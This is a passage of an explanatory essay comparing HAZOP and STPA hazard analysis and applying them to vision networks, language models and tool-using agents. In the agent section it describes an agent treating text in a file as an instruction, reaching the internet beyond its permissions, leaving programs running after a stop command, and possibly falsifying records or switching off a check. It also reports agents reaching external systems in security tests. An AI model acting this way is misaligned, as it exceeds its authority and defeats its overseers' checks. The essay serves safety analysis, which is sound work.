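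2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and processes with the highest authority at the top. Arrows show commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. For each command, they look for unsafe control actions of four kinds: the controller does not provide the command when safety requires it; provides it when it is unsafe; provides it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or applies it too long.
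4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

The analysts then turn the results into safety constraints for the designers. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson shows why the wording matters with the example of a controller that cuts off a high-power source when somebody opens its door. "The power must be off when the door is open" omits the case where the controller cannot determine the door's position, so she prefers "when the door is not closed".

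### An automatic train door

The two methods are easier to compare on one system. In this invented example, a computer opens and closes the doors of a train. The designers want it to open the doors on the platform side once the train has stopped at a platform, and to close them before the train leaves. A sensor measures the train's speed by counting the turns of a wheel.

For STPA, the analysts treat death or injury as the loss and list three hazards: the doors are open when the train is moving or away from a platform, a door closes on somebody, and passengers cannot get out in an emergency. The table gives the unsafe control actions for the two commands.

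| Command | Not provided | Provided when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Doors stay shut during a fire | Doors open on the side away from the platform | Doors open before the train has stopped | Doors open only part of the way, and passengers cannot get out quickly |
| Close | Doors stay open as the train leaves | Doors close on a passenger | Doors close after the train has started | Motor keeps pushing against a trapped arm |

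In the fourth step, the analysts search the control loop for possible causes of each entry. The doors could stay shut during a fire because the door motor has lost power or because the speed sensor wrongly shows that the train is moving. They could also stay shut when every part is working, because the train has stopped in a tunnel and the computer is following its rule about platforms.

In a HAZOP of the same door, the node is the computer's "open" signal, and the intent is to open the doors on the platform side once the train has stopped at a platform.

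| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Doors do not open at a platform | Broken cable | Passengers cannot get off |
| As well as | Doors on the other side open too | Wrong entry in the list of platforms | Passenger falls onto the track |
| Early | Doors open before the train has stopped | Wheels lock and slide on wet rails, so the sensor shows zero speed | Passenger falls out |
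| Late | Doors open a minute after the train stops | Overloaded computer | Train runs late |

The "early" row describes an interaction accident, and HAZOP finds it. The brakes have locked the wheels, the sensor correctly reports that the wheels are not turning, and the computer opens the doors as programmed. An STPA analyst would attribute the same event to a wrong process model.

The HAZOP table does not include a fire in the tunnel. The doors are supposed to stay shut there, so a computer that keeps them shut is not deviating from the intent. An alert team might still raise the question, perhaps through one of Primatech's "global nodes". The STPA analysts found the problem only because they had listed being unable to escape as a hazard at the start. If they had forgotten to list it, they would have marked the doors' failure to open as harmless.

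Thomas, who wrote the main STPA handbook with Leveson, has devised a procedure that makes such gaps less likely. Analysts consider each command under every combination of the relevant conditions. For the train, these might be whether it is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether something blocks the doorway and whether there is an emergency. Four yes-or-no conditions give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. With two commands, each of which the computer may or may not send, there are 64 cases before anyone considers timing. One combination is a stationary train away from a platform, with clear doorways and an emergency on board. Analysts who work through the whole list will therefore consider the tunnel fire, provided someone has included "emergency" among the conditions.

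Once analysts find the problem, they still have to decide what to do about it. If the doors opened automatically in the tunnel, passengers might step in front of another train. A manual release for the crew might be better, but then both the crew and the computer would control the doors, and the analysts would have to study what happens when the two give conflicting commands.

### Similar prompts, different starting points

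STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action look much like guide words. "Not provided" corresponds to "no", and the timing prompts to "early", "late", "before" and "after". "Stopped too soon or applied too long" corresponds to "less" or "more" for duration. "Provided when unsafe" covers what HAZOP teams would look for under "as well as" and "other than", and SHARD's analysts under "commission". None of the four kinds is specifically for a command with the wrong content, such as an incorrect speed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which describes STPA for a medical robot, lists "inappropriate content" among its prompts, which is close to SHARD's "value".

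Leveson acknowledges the resemblance in *Engineering a Safer World*, but says the methods differ in the model that the team examines. HAZOP uses a diagram of the plant's physical parts, while STPA uses a diagram of who or what controls what. This affects what people notice, because the control diagram has an arrow for feedback, which gives analysts a reason to ask how the computer detects that a door has closed. The diagram can also include managers and regulators, who do not appear on a piping and instrumentation diagram. Leveson traced the Moerdijk accident to operators who had written their own start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and to inspectors who mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

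The standard by which a team judges each command matters more than the drawing, which HAZOP teams can change. SHARD's analysts, for example, already apply guide words to data flows. STPA analysts compare each command with a list of hazards for the whole system, while HAZOP teams compare it with what the designers wanted that part to do. If a HAZOP team studied the train door using Leveson's control diagram but kept the designers' intent as its standard, it would still find nothing wrong in the tunnel. If it kept its own drawing but asked how passengers might be unable to escape, it would have a good chance of finding the problem.

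Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*. They write that HAZOP assumes the intended functions do not themselves cause accidents, so it does little to help find flaws in them. That is true of the standard procedure. Pumfrey's preliminary check of the intended behaviour partly corrects this, but STPA includes such a check in every entry in the table.

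### Head-to-head studies

Heikkilä and colleagues at VTT, a Finnish research centre, compared the two methods on a design for driverless machines that carry containers round a port. The machines would share roads with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP. They had several years' experience of the older methods, but only one member of the STPA team had used STPA before.

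The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, many involving commands that arrived late or in the wrong order. Heikkilä and colleagues attributed the overlap to the similar prompts. They had thought that the freedom to add guide words in HAZOP might help with hazards peculiar to driverless machines, but they identified no new words that would.

This is useful evidence that HAZOP can deal with such systems to some extent. It does not measure how much either method misses, because Heikkilä and colleagues relied on the participants' judgement and reported no counts. The teams also defined the system together and exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

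The other main comparison strongly favours STPA, and Leveson considers it the most scientific so far. Jamal and colleagues (2022) studied the section of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. An experienced team had completed a HAZOP before the plant started up, and independent reviewers had checked it. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, but the team had not foreseen a hydrogen fire that later occurred. A separate team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the start-up.

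| | Container machines | Fertiliser plant |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP team | Two researchers | Experienced team of several disciplines |
| STPA team | Three researchers | Less than half the size of the HAZOP team |
| Time | Similar for both | STPA took less than half as long |
| Measure | Participants' judgement | Comparison of findings with each other and with a real incident |
| Found by both | Most scenarios, especially wrong timing or order | Physical failures and deviations, such as a blocked valve |
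| Found by STPA alone | No specific scenarios reported | Causes of the fire; other problems with automation and human behaviour |
| Found by HAZOP alone | No specific scenarios reported | None reported |

The HAZOP team had missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down automatically. According to Leveson, it had also given too little attention to missing logic in the controllers, missing feedback, conflicting commands and operators' assumptions about the automation. The STPA team found the causes of the fire and recommended changes that would have prevented it, although its members knew the plant less well.

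The result is impressive, but the test was unfair to HAZOP. The researchers judged the methods against an accident that the HAZOP had already failed to predict, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fairer trial would also include plants where something had gone wrong after an STPA study. The STPA team could question people who knew the plant, and its members may have guessed that there was a reason they were asked to study that section. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made or whether the HAZOP's 436 actions included anything important that the team missed.

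The evaluation was also not independent of STPA's supporters. Leveson developed the method, and her reference for the study appears to list Thomas among its authors. The findings could still be right, but this is a reason for people with no stake in the outcome to repeat the study.

Other figures are harder to interpret. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson reports that NASA's own analysis of a new safety management programme identified about 100 risks, while her group at MIT found about 250, including all of NASA's. She admits that nobody can tell whether NASA missed the others or considered and discarded them. NASA was not using HAZOP, so the comparison is weak evidence about guide words. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies STPA to AI models, cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose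 earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They found a lot for the effort, but no second team tried HAZOP on the same service, so the result can't be compared with HAZOP's.

In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this. Leveson and Thomas explain that they left references out because they were writing a manual, but readers still cannot check the claim. Heikkilä and colleagues looked at earlier comparisons from the process industry and railways and could not conclude that either method was clearly better.

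Leveson herself now writes that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP. She complains that published studies often compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners, or use examples too simple to show a difference. Both complaints are reasonable, and the first applies in part to the Finnish study. They also leave the handbook's claim with little support.

### The case for keeping HAZOP

STPA needs experienced analysts, which gives HAZOP a practical advantage. Heikkilä and colleagues found that people new to HAZOP easily understood the idea of a deviation, and a good leader could guide them through the rest. STPA required everyone to learn new terms and think about feedback loops. Its long written scenarios were consistent and easy to trace, but they hindered group work and made it hard to pick out the most important problems. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled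 Systems* (2022) also describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and explain, though its writers were adapting HAZOP and had reason to prefer it.

The Finnish researchers found the last step of STPA less clearly defined than the others. Thomas has since responded with a more formal procedure. Its aims, listed in his 2025 slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, include helping beginners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. Suokas had found a similar weakness in HAZOP's search for causes.

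Leveson claims that analysts can use STPA before a design exists, which would be an important advantage over HAZOP. But Heikkilä and colleagues found it very difficult to draw the control structure without a detailed description of the system. They still thought the attempt worthwhile, because gaps in the diagram showed designers what they had not yet decided.

HAZOP's supporters can also answer the objection by treating interactions as nodes. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) does this for robots that work among people. It combines guide words with UML (Unified Modeling Language), a family of diagrams that software engineers use to describe systems. Some of these diagrams show who sends which message to whom, and in what order.

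A robot might help a patient to stand by lifting when the patient grips two handles and presses a button. If the team applies the guide word "early" to the lift, it will ask how the robot could start before the patient has a firm grip. The patient could lean on the button while reaching for the second handle. This is a natural movement, and the button and the robot would both be working. A study of the robot's motors and sensors one by one would probably not have included it.

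Guiochet wanted engineers to use HAZOP-UML from the start of development, which also answers part of the complaint about late studies. He reports that research projects applied it successfully and that robot manufacturers had begun to use it. However, he was describing his own method, and although its adoption shows that manufacturers found it practical, it doesn't show that the method finds as much as STPA would.

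Researchers, including Kramer and colleagues in 2020, have also used HAZOP-like methods for automated driving. A team can take a traffic situation as its node. For example, a driver using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front might set it to 110 km/h and follow a slower car off a motorway. On the bend of the slip road, the radar stops detecting the car ahead, so the controller speeds up towards the set speed. A team that applies "more speed" to this situation identifies the danger, even though the radar and the controller are working as their designers intended.

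The team must still choose the right intent. The acceleration is a deviation if the team writes "keep to a speed that is safe for the road", but not if it writes "return to the set speed when the road ahead is clear". The team must also think to include the slip road. A chemical plant's drawing shows every line the team has to cover, but no drawing shows everything that might happen on a road.

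## Applying the method to systems that learn

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians has to handle whatever appears on the road. Its software turns camera images into a description of the scene, and engineers usually test it on collections of images whose right answers they know. They cannot test every image, because there are about 10<sup>739,811</sup> possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels. Somebody therefore has to decide which situations to include.

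### CV-HAZOP: guide words for light and cameras

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used guide words to make that decision for computer vision (CV), the extraction of information from images. Their study covers the scene, the camera and the test images, so it applies both to hand-written programs and to components trained on data.

In CV-HAZOP, information flows through the nodes, as fluid does on a chemical plant. The information leaves the objects in a scene as light, passes through air or fog, enters the camera, becomes digital data and reaches the program. Anything that loses or distorts it on the way counts as a hazard, so "hazard" here means something that makes the software perform worse, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

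The model has seven nodes: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the program. The nodes have 52 parameters in total. Those of the medium include its transparency, its colour and the particles in it. The researchers added ten guide words to the basic seven, mostly for space and time, such as "close" and "spatial periodic" (forming a regular pattern).

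| Node and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Single object: texture | No | The surface is uniform | The program cannot match points between two images |
| Group of objects: positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one with another |
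| Group of objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program treats the mirrored scene as real |
| Camera electronics: exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Lost detail |

Multiplying 52 parameters by 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine computer vision experts a year. At least three of them worked through each node independently before comparing results, whereas an ordinary HAZOP team discusses each deviation together from the start.

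The researchers then tried the list on stereo vision, in which a program judges distance by matching points in images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant, rejected 552, and could not settle the other 106 by looking at images alone. Next they searched three widely used test collections for at least one example of each relevant hazard. The last column is the fraction of the 289 hazards that they found.

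| Collection | Scenes | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of relevant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Road | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the best collection therefore lacked about three-quarters of the hazards that the experts thought relevant. Many of these involved several light sources, the medium, or sensor faults.

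To find out whether the hazards mattered, the researchers marked the parts of each image that contained a hazard and ran six stereo programs on the images. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

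The KITTI results were erratic because more than half the pixels had no reference distance to compare with the program's answer. The laser scanner that supplied those distances often failed on reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. Stereo programs also have trouble with these, so a test can lack reference data where the software most needs testing.

Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that different analysts could read the same general entry in the list in considerably different ways. The researchers therefore wrote one precise description for each entry that applied to stereo vision and removed duplicates, which left 117 entries. They found reliable examples of 48 in the collections they examined and no examples of 50. The other 19 presumably had examples that were too small, disputed or without reference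 distances.

The 50 missing hazards included dried mud on one lens, a cracked lens, one sensor slightly out of focus, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. Cars often get mud on their lenses, but a manufacturer that relied on these collections would have learned nothing about it. The programs in the second trial included a neural network, and images with hazards again tended to be the difficult ones, so the list can also be used to predict trouble for a learned component.

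This is good evidence that the guide words help experts find gaps in test data. It does not show how many hazards the experts missed, because nobody compared the list with failures on the road. The list has continued to grow, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports more than 1,000 entries. Zendel and colleagues accept that one image of each hazard is not enough to show how often a program fails.

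### HILLS: from the vehicle to the layers of a network

CV-HAZOP treats the program as just one of seven nodes. Qi, Conmy and colleagues tried to analyse the program's internals in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, which describes a method they call HILLS. Their example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that uses a camera and YOLO, a neural network that detects objects, to find a dock.

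A neural network is a chain of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's results. Training software adjusts the numbers in the layers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels that people have given to a large set of examples.

HILLS divides the study into three levels: the vehicle, the development of the network, and the network itself. The table gives one entry from each level.

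| Level | Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Data from camera to detector | No action | Sensor briefly sends nothing | Erratic course | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Somebody makes a mistake | Low accuracy | Check the labels |
| Network | Feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Too few layers | Wrong outputs | Add layers |

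At the development level, "more" and "less" refer to the amount of data. The researchers also added five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

The development level is a useful addition. A chemical engineer can usually inspect a pump without knowing who made it, but a labelling mistake is not visible in the finished network, so someone has to look for it while the labels are still available.

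The third level is much less convincing. Its entries concern design choices, such as the number of layers or the speed of learning, and usually give the consequence as "wrong outputs" or lost information. None of them describes what the network learned. "Imprecise extraction" also makes sense only if somebody knows what precise extraction would look like in that layer. A team could complete these rows without finding out whether the vehicle misses docks in muddy water, at an angle or only when a fish swims past.

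Qi and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps. They link the levels by matching guide words, so that "no localisation" in the detector might explain "no action" in the vehicle. They accept that this works only when the analysts choose the same words. They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that combines the probabilities of causes and effects, but its probabilities are illustrative and they leave its practical use as an open problem.

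They assume that remedies at the upper levels are easier, so analysts may stop there once they have dealt with every hazard they found. This saves work but lets a team skip the level that made a new method necessary. The published example covers only the vehicle's perception and includes no comparison with known faults, so it shows only that engineers can fill in the tables.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) used HAZOP on learned components before HILLS did, combining it with fault trees. Systems that don't learn can also need new guide words. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes HAZOP as apparently unsuitable for vehicles without modification, because the standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Guiochet notes that there is no systematic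 way to adapt the words to a new field, so the result depends on whoever does it. The five words added in HILLS may be enough for a network, but no reason is given for thinking they are.

### A pedestrian detector and the four assumptions

HAZOP assumes that a system's intent is stated, its parts can be traced, the causes of deviations are known, and its design is stable. A hypothetical pedestrian detector shows where each assumption holds.

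A camera on a car sends 20 images a second to a neural network. The network outputs a box around each person and an estimated distance, and a conventional program brakes if a box lies in the car's path. The node is the signal from the network to the braking program.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A person gets no box | Mud on the lens, or low sun | Fit a lens washer; add a radar that can also trigger the brakes |
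| As well as | A poster of a person gets a box | A flat picture resembles a person | Compare the estimated distance with the radar's |
| Part of | The box covers only a head, so the distance is wrong | A parked car hides the body | Use the radar's distance |
| Late | The box arrives half a second late | Overloaded processor | Attach the time to each image; slow the car if the data is old |
| Other than | A person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist | Labellers followed different rules | Write one rule and relabel the images |

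The study works so far. At 50 km/h the car travels about seven metres in half a second, so the fourth row alone might make the meeting worthwhile. But suppose the lens is clean, the light is good, the processor is fast, and the network still draws no box around a person. Writing "network error" as the cause would only repeat the deviation.

The designers' intent is for the network to put a box around every person near enough to matter, in time for the car to stop. They cannot write out what a person looks like, so they train the network on labelled images instead. Those images may not include anyone in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress or wearing a carnival costume, so a network that matches every label can still fail to do what the designers want.

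An engineer can draw a neural network's layers in a row, like vessels on a plant, but engineers don't assign a specific function to each layer. Training spreads the work across all the layers at once, and a single weight may affect the boxes that the network draws around both children and cyclists. A HAZOP team can therefore label a layer as a node but can't analyse it as one, because the layer has no design intent to deviate from.

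A chemist can explain why too much of one reactant makes a reactor explode, and the explanation covers cases that nobody has tried. Engineers can explain why fog reduces contrast, and CV-HAZOP collects this kind of knowledge. But they often cannot explain why a network misses one person and detects another a step to the left. They can test a possible cause by changing the image and checking whether the network then detects the person, but a cause found this way may not apply to the next case.

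Where explanation fails, engineers have to count. Suppose the detector misses a fraction *p* of people in certain conditions. The chance that *N* independent test cases contain no miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, the engineers need this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is exactly one in 1,000:

0.999<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≈ 3,000

The system must detect 3,000 people without one miss, and they must be different people because 20 images of the same person in one second are not independent. Five kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four postures make 100 combinations, and testing each of them this way would need 300,000 people. The team still has to choose the combinations, and guide words can help with that, but they cannot replace the count of people tested.

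**Stability.** If the manufacturer replaces the lens, the team can reopen just the worksheet rows about the lens. Retraining the network with more images of wheelchairs may change every weight, and the detector may start to miss people it used to detect, so the earlier test results apply only to the old version. Even if the network stays the same for five years, its surroundings may change, for example when electric scooters first appear there.

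### What a team can review, and what resists review

Most of the system around the network still meets HAZOP's assumptions.

| Part of the system | A question for the team | How far a review can go |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | What if one lens is muddy? | Far: the causes are physical |
| Data collection | Are there fewer images from winter nights? | Far, if somebody recorded when and where each image came from |
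| Labelling | What if two people apply different rules? | Far: others can relabel a sample |
| Interfaces | What if a box arrives late or the distance is in the wrong unit? | Far, as with other software |
| Fallback | What does the car do without the detector? | Far, if the car can tell that the detector has failed |
| Updates | Who decides that a new version is safe to install? | The procedure, yes; the effect of the new weights needs fresh tests |
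| Learned function | Why does this person get no box? | Not far: tests can measure misses, but there is no list of causes |

The condition in the fallback row is hard to meet in the car. The batch reactor's cooling controller was designed to receive a temperature every second, so it could detect a missing reading. The braking program cannot detect a missed pedestrian this way, because the network's output is the same as for an empty road and nothing in it would trigger a fallback. The car needs a second source of information, such as the radar, that does not fail for the same reasons.

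People have also applied FMEA to the work around the model. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) lists a 2025 paper on "ML FMEA", which looks for failures in the steps of developing a machine-learning component. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers mislabelled data, changes to outside tools, unclear lines for reporting problems, and people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

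The same work also lists failures of the model itself, such as hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements. The term helps sort incidents after they happen, but a team that writes "hallucination" on a worksheet still has to find out which questions will lead to one.

### From code generators to agents

The intent is even harder to state for language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, because users supply the intent. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI examined Codex, an early model that wrote programs from requests in ordinary English. The researchers found the hazards of such models too poorly understood for an ordinary hazard analysis, so they first evaluated what Codex could do.

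Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, coped with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and whether its program was right often depended on a single word in the request. The study's order of work matters more than that model's limits, because it reverses the order used in HAZOP. A HAZOP team begins with what the designers meant a part to do, while Khlaaf and colleagues had to find out by experiment what the model could do before they could ask what might go wrong.

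For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each and ten more on discussion. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so their opinions of the two methods were first impressions.

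Their accounts of their own work are more informative. They had no common definition of risk. Some companies made ethical review voluntary, and after a launch there was no rigorous way to find harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. One product manager could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check test data shared by several products. A HAZOP recorder has to name someone responsible for every action, and that company might have had nobody to name, however well its staff understood the model.

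Since then, most of the published attempts have used STPA or FMEA instead of HAZOP. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent that does research inside an AI company. Some of the causes he found had little to do with the model. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers object, or nobody might check that a reset had worked. A HAZOP team could find the missing check by applying "no" to the reset, but it would need a node for the company's management to find the lack of authority.

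Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He illustrates this with a few selected cases and does not claim that only STPA could find those causes. Nobody did a HAZOP of the same agent for comparison.

Later analysts have widened the search.

- *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA for ethics and counts lost fairness or reputation among the losses.
- *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) deals with several agents working together. Its failure modes include errors that cascade from one agent to the next, and "monoculture collapse", where similar agents share the same weakness. The two identical flight-data computers at NATS had the second problem.
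- *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a mismatch between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.
- *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* stays closest to HAZOP. It extends SHARD's guide word "value" from wrong data to wrong physical actions, such as a robot that uses too much force.

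The third of these works drops HAZOP's assumption that the design is stable and requires continued checking instead. This makes sense for a model that its developer updates often, but it only works if somebody can measure the model's capabilities. Khlaaf and colleagues had found that this took a lot of expert effort even for Codex.

### An agent that chooses its own means

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that receives a general goal, splits it into smaller tasks and carries them out with tools, such as other programs. The agent looks at the results, changes its plan and continues until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. People check it much less often than it acts.

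Suppose a company gives an agent this goal: "Find out why the sales report is wrong and correct it." The agent can read and write files, run programs and send email inside the company. A HAZOP team could begin by examining the connections between the agent and everything else.

| Node | Guide word | Deviation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connection | More | The agent can reach the internet as well as the company's files | Block all other addresses, and test the block from inside |
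| File permissions | More | The agent can change the original sales records | Give it a copy |
| Approval | Early | The agent sends the new report before a manager has read it | Make the mail program wait for approval |
| Stop command | No | Programs that the agent started keep running | Stop those programs too |
| Incoming text | As well as | A file contains a sentence that the agent treats as an instruction | Limit what the agent can do after it reads files from outside |

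Each row concerns something that people set up and can inspect. For example, the designers know which addresses the agent should reach, so a connection that reaches others is an obvious departure from their intent, whatever model the agent uses.

The agent's choice of means is harder to examine with guide words. The agent could correct the faulty formula in the report, change a sales record so that the totals agree, switch off the check that revealed the error, or email a colleague and ask. It has permission for all of these, and the goal does not specify which are acceptable. "Other than" covers every unwanted plan, so it is too broad to give the team much help. The same guide word was useful on the line from tank A because only a few other materials could plausibly have been in the tank.

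If the agent has 20 kinds of action and takes ten steps, there are 20<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about ten trillion, not counting differences in what it writes in the files and emails. A conventional controller may also have too many states to test, but its programmers decided what it should do in them.

*ARGOS* (2026) makes the same objection to hazard analysis for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Analysts usually start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a user's instructions can create a task that is not on the list. A robot may be able to lift a box safely but not a pan of hot oil. The objection is sound, although stressing the failings of other methods also helps the paper promote its own.

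The other assumptions also fit poorly. An agent plans inside the model, where a team cannot trace the process from part to part. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes even existing lists of agents' faults for not connecting failures to components. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and the agent may behave differently after reading a new file even though nobody has changed the system.

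The team can do better by working backwards from the outputs, as SHARD's analysts did. The agent can harm the company only by changing a file, sending a message, running a program or using some other connection. If it has only a copy of the sales records, it cannot falsify the original, so the team does not have to foresee the plan that would lead it to do so. This approach works well for an agent with four tools and narrow permissions, but badly for one that can write and run any program, because almost any harm a computer can do is then a possible output.

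In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents had reached external computer systems during security tests. Part of the HAZOP for such a test is easy to write with hindsight. The node is the connection between the test and the outside world, the intent is that the agent can reach only the test machines, and the guide word "more" gives the deviation "more network access than intended". The team would then look for causes, such as a wrong setting, and might ask someone to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each test.

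Hindsight may make the method look better than it is. The row seems obvious because the outcome is known, but a real team might have listed the existing block as an adequate safeguard and gone on to the next guide word. The team also could not have learned from the row what an agent would do with the extra access, since that depends on the agent's plan. But the team could have recommended a second, independent block without predicting the plan.

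### What standards and developers ask for

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to certain protections once their models reach certain capabilities. In 2025, Mylius examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. He found that the companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and experts' forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but none described a systematic method such as HAZOP. Companies revise these documents, so his finding applies to the 2024 and 2025 versions.

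A framework of this kind suits severe hazards that people have already identified, but it is less help in finding others. Mylius wants developers to publish the method they use to search for hazards, which would at least let outsiders judge it.

He also cites the International Organization for Standardization's 2018 guidelines on risk management, which call for the systematic identification of risks. These guidelines are not specific to AI, and a company could follow them using HAZOP, STPA or another method. The American rule for chemical plants, by contrast, lists acceptable methods and specifies who must be on the team.

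### Whether an incomplete study is worth having

The case for using HAZOP anyway is that people overlook ordinary things. Researchers had used the stereo vision collections for years before a list of guide words revealed that none included a picture of mud on one lens. Mylius argues more generally that without a systematic method, nobody can check how much an analysis has covered. A record of each step also shows what to revisit when the system changes. These benefits don't depend on the study being complete. Checking whether each connection could allow more access than intended takes an afternoon and may reveal an oversight.

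The opposite view is that a full table makes the job look finished. Qi and colleagues write that HILLS aims to cover all potential hazards, yet its entries for the network mostly end in a general failure. A manager who counted rows would see that the team had examined the network and might approve the vehicle. Some chemical companies had this problem with much simpler equipment, when they treated a completed HAZOP as sufficient and never followed up its actions.

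Language models may make it worse, because they can fill in a table without a meeting. Mylius counts this as an advantage of structured methods, since a model can do small, well-defined tasks and people can check each one. But he cites researchers who consider such use experimental until somebody shows that it works.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool of this kind that produced an STPA of itself. One hazard it listed was that an analysis could fail its automatic checks, or never go through them, and still reach the reader as though it had passed. Another was that an entry could lose its link to the hazard behind it, so that a reviewer could not spot the gaps. These warnings are sensible, but they came from the tool whose reliability was in question, and a well-written list of its own faults does not show that it found them all.

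Mylius recommends avoiding excessive paperwork by keeping the analysis focused on action, drawing on the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. For a learned component, this means asking in every row whether the safeguard still works when the network is wrong. A radar that can trigger the brakes independently would still work, while retraining with more images counts as a safeguard only once a new test shows that the network misses less often.

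The worksheet should also separate known causes from unknown ones. If the team enters "network error" as the cause of the missed pedestrian, that can lead everyone to stop looking for the actual cause. "Cause unknown" looks worse, but it lets whoever has to approve the car see why it needs the radar.
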